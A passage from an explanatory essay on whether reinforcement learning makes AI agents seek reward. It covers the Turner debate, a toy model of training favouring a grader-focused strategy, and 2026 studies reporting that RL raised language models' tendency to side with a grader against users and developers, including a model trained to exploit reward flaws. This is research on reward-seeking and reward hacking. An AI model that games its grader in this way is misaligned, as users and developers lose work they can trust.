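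His conclusion is more cautious than the title. He expects capable agents to have some weaker desires for reward, and he grants that agents that care strongly about it can't be ruled out, since some people do. In 2022, he saw no more reason for an early-stage agent to think about reward than about the colour of the walls in its room. In 2025 he added that he hadn't understood at the time that a language model can already have thoughts about reward from pretraining, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

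### Does training favour policies that seek reward?

Several objections in the discussion below the essay don't rely on a convergence theorem. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human preferences, argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task. Gradient descent usually moves toward policies with higher scores, so he expected it to select the first kind over time. He also considered the evidence from human behaviour weak, because human brains seem to do much besides search for policies that get high reward.

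This argument is directly about whether agents will seek reward, so Turner's point about exploration in the convergence proofs doesn't rebut it. The argument assumes that the reward-seeking policy scores higher during training and that gradient descent can find that policy.

Lukas Finnveden argued that the first assumption is often true. If reward and task completion differed only when the AI seized control of its reward, the difference might never appear in training. But an AI that learns from human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which action the person will rate highest.

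A simple model shows the effect of such a small gap. In each episode, a policy either does the task, which scores 1, or works out what the grader will reward, which scores 1.05. A single parameter sets the probability p of the second strategy through a softmax. Each training step follows the exact gradient with a step size of 1, which changes the parameter by 0.05p(1 − p).

| Initial probability of the grader-focused strategy | Training steps until it reaches one half |
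|---|---|
| 1% | About 2,200 |
| One in a million | About 20 million |
| 0 | Never |

If the two strategies scored the same, none of these probabilities would change. The model supports Christiano and Finnveden on the direction of training, since any lasting gap in score favours the grader-focused strategy. It also supports part of Turner's account, because how fast training shifts the policy towards that strategy depends on how often the policy already uses it. Pretraining on text about graders, rewards and tests could therefore matter a great deal.

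Steve Byrnes, who studies reinforcement learning in brains, described how an agent could keep the probability near 0. If reward and task completion coincide in the first few episodes, the agent may come to want the task, the reward or both. If it mostly wants the task and becomes clever enough to understand its own training, it may avoid situations where the two no longer coincide, because entering them would change what it wants. A person might avoid an addictive drug for the same reason. Byrnes proposed softening Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily" try to maximize reward. He also replied to Finnveden that other pressures, such as regularization, which penalises some policies more than others, can outweigh a slightly higher reward.

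Turner gave a similar example, in which an agent has been trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry, and a blueberry worth 100 lies in a maze. If the agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its preferences, it can stay out of the maze. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, objected that an agent that can predict the effect of the update can also predict the larger reward, and would go and get it. But an agent can predict a reward without choosing it, as the greedy and lowest-entry agents show. The agent's choice depends on what its earlier training has made it prefer, which is the point in dispute.

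Byrnes's argument shows that even a clever agent in an ordinary training process could end up not seeking reward, but not that this is likely. For this to happen, the agent must learn about its training before the gap has shaped it, control its own exploration, and be able to avoid the situations where the gap exists. Finnveden's small gaps occur in almost every episode, so avoiding them would be much harder than staying out of one maze.

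Richard Ngo pointed out that agents might learn other goals before training converges, even if they don't deliberately avoid anything. If Christiano meant optimal policies, Ngo wanted to know why those were the most important case. He was questioning the relevance of the limit. The convergence theorem describes what happens after unlimited training, but developers deploy systems after a finite amount. In the model above, an agent with a one in a million chance of using the grader-focused strategy has hardly changed after 2,200 steps. Ngo also thought that Turner had greatly overstated his case, and that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner believed.

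Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) gives a reason to expect reward-seeking, which is a simple goal and leads to high scores without unnecessary steps of reasoning. But the same is true of several similar goals, such as being selected for deployment, so there is also reason to doubt that reward would be the exact target. The essay calls these goals fitness-seeking.

### Agents that plan or learn to learn

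On 18 September 2023, Turner added a note to his essay that restricts it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't use a model of the environment to plan. He had already granted in the original essay that AIXI maximises reward. He later wrote that the essay's lesson extends beyond policy gradients, but not to a system whose decisions come mainly from an explicit search for reward. This excludes a program that runs value iteration before every action.

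The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that the claim fails even with this restriction, because a policy-gradient method can train a network that itself learns to maximise reward. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which pays. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone then stops training and swaps the levers, it keeps pulling the left one and gets no reward. A second network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and is trained through many swaps. After a new swap, it fails a few times and then changes levers, although its weights no longer change.

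The second network can behave much as if it were calculating the odds that the levers have been swapped. Suppose the good lever pays three quarters of the time and the bad one a quarter. Each failure on the lever that had been good then triples the odds of a swap. If the odds against a swap were 100 to 1, four failures in a row bring them to 100 to 81, and a fifth makes a swap more likely than not. In this case, the network that maximises reward should change levers after five failures.

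Gwern's example shows that an agent can optimise reward even if the algorithm that trained it doesn't plan. It also shows how training can produce behaviour that responds to reward even if the agent never explores a way to take over its reward signal. But the example depends on the network receiving its rewards as input and on training that made attention to them useful. It also doesn't show what the network would do if the reward in its input differed from the reward used in training, since the two are always the same in the example. A language model often receives no explicit reward during an episode, so it would have to infer from the text how someone will score its output.

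### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments suggest that training can make language models more responsive to what they believe a grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents to change their beliefs about a grader. They then measured how often the models sided with the grader when its supposed preferences conflicted with what users or developers wanted. This tendency rose through reinforcement learning. Apollo Research reports a sensitivity of 24% for an earlier checkpoint of one model and 40% for the model itself. When the researchers trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its rewards, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33% to 86%. This method gives better evidence than reading a model's reasoning,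 because it changes the belief and measures the effect on behaviour. In an earlier study of such reasoning, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that references to rewards, grading and oversight became more common over some of the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 and newer models. The results of both studies count against the view that training never strengthens reward-directed behaviour, although no convergence theorem covers these models. They don't show that ordinary training produces reward optimizers in Turner's sense, since a 40% shift is far from a reliable choice of reward over the task. They also don't show whether the models value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.
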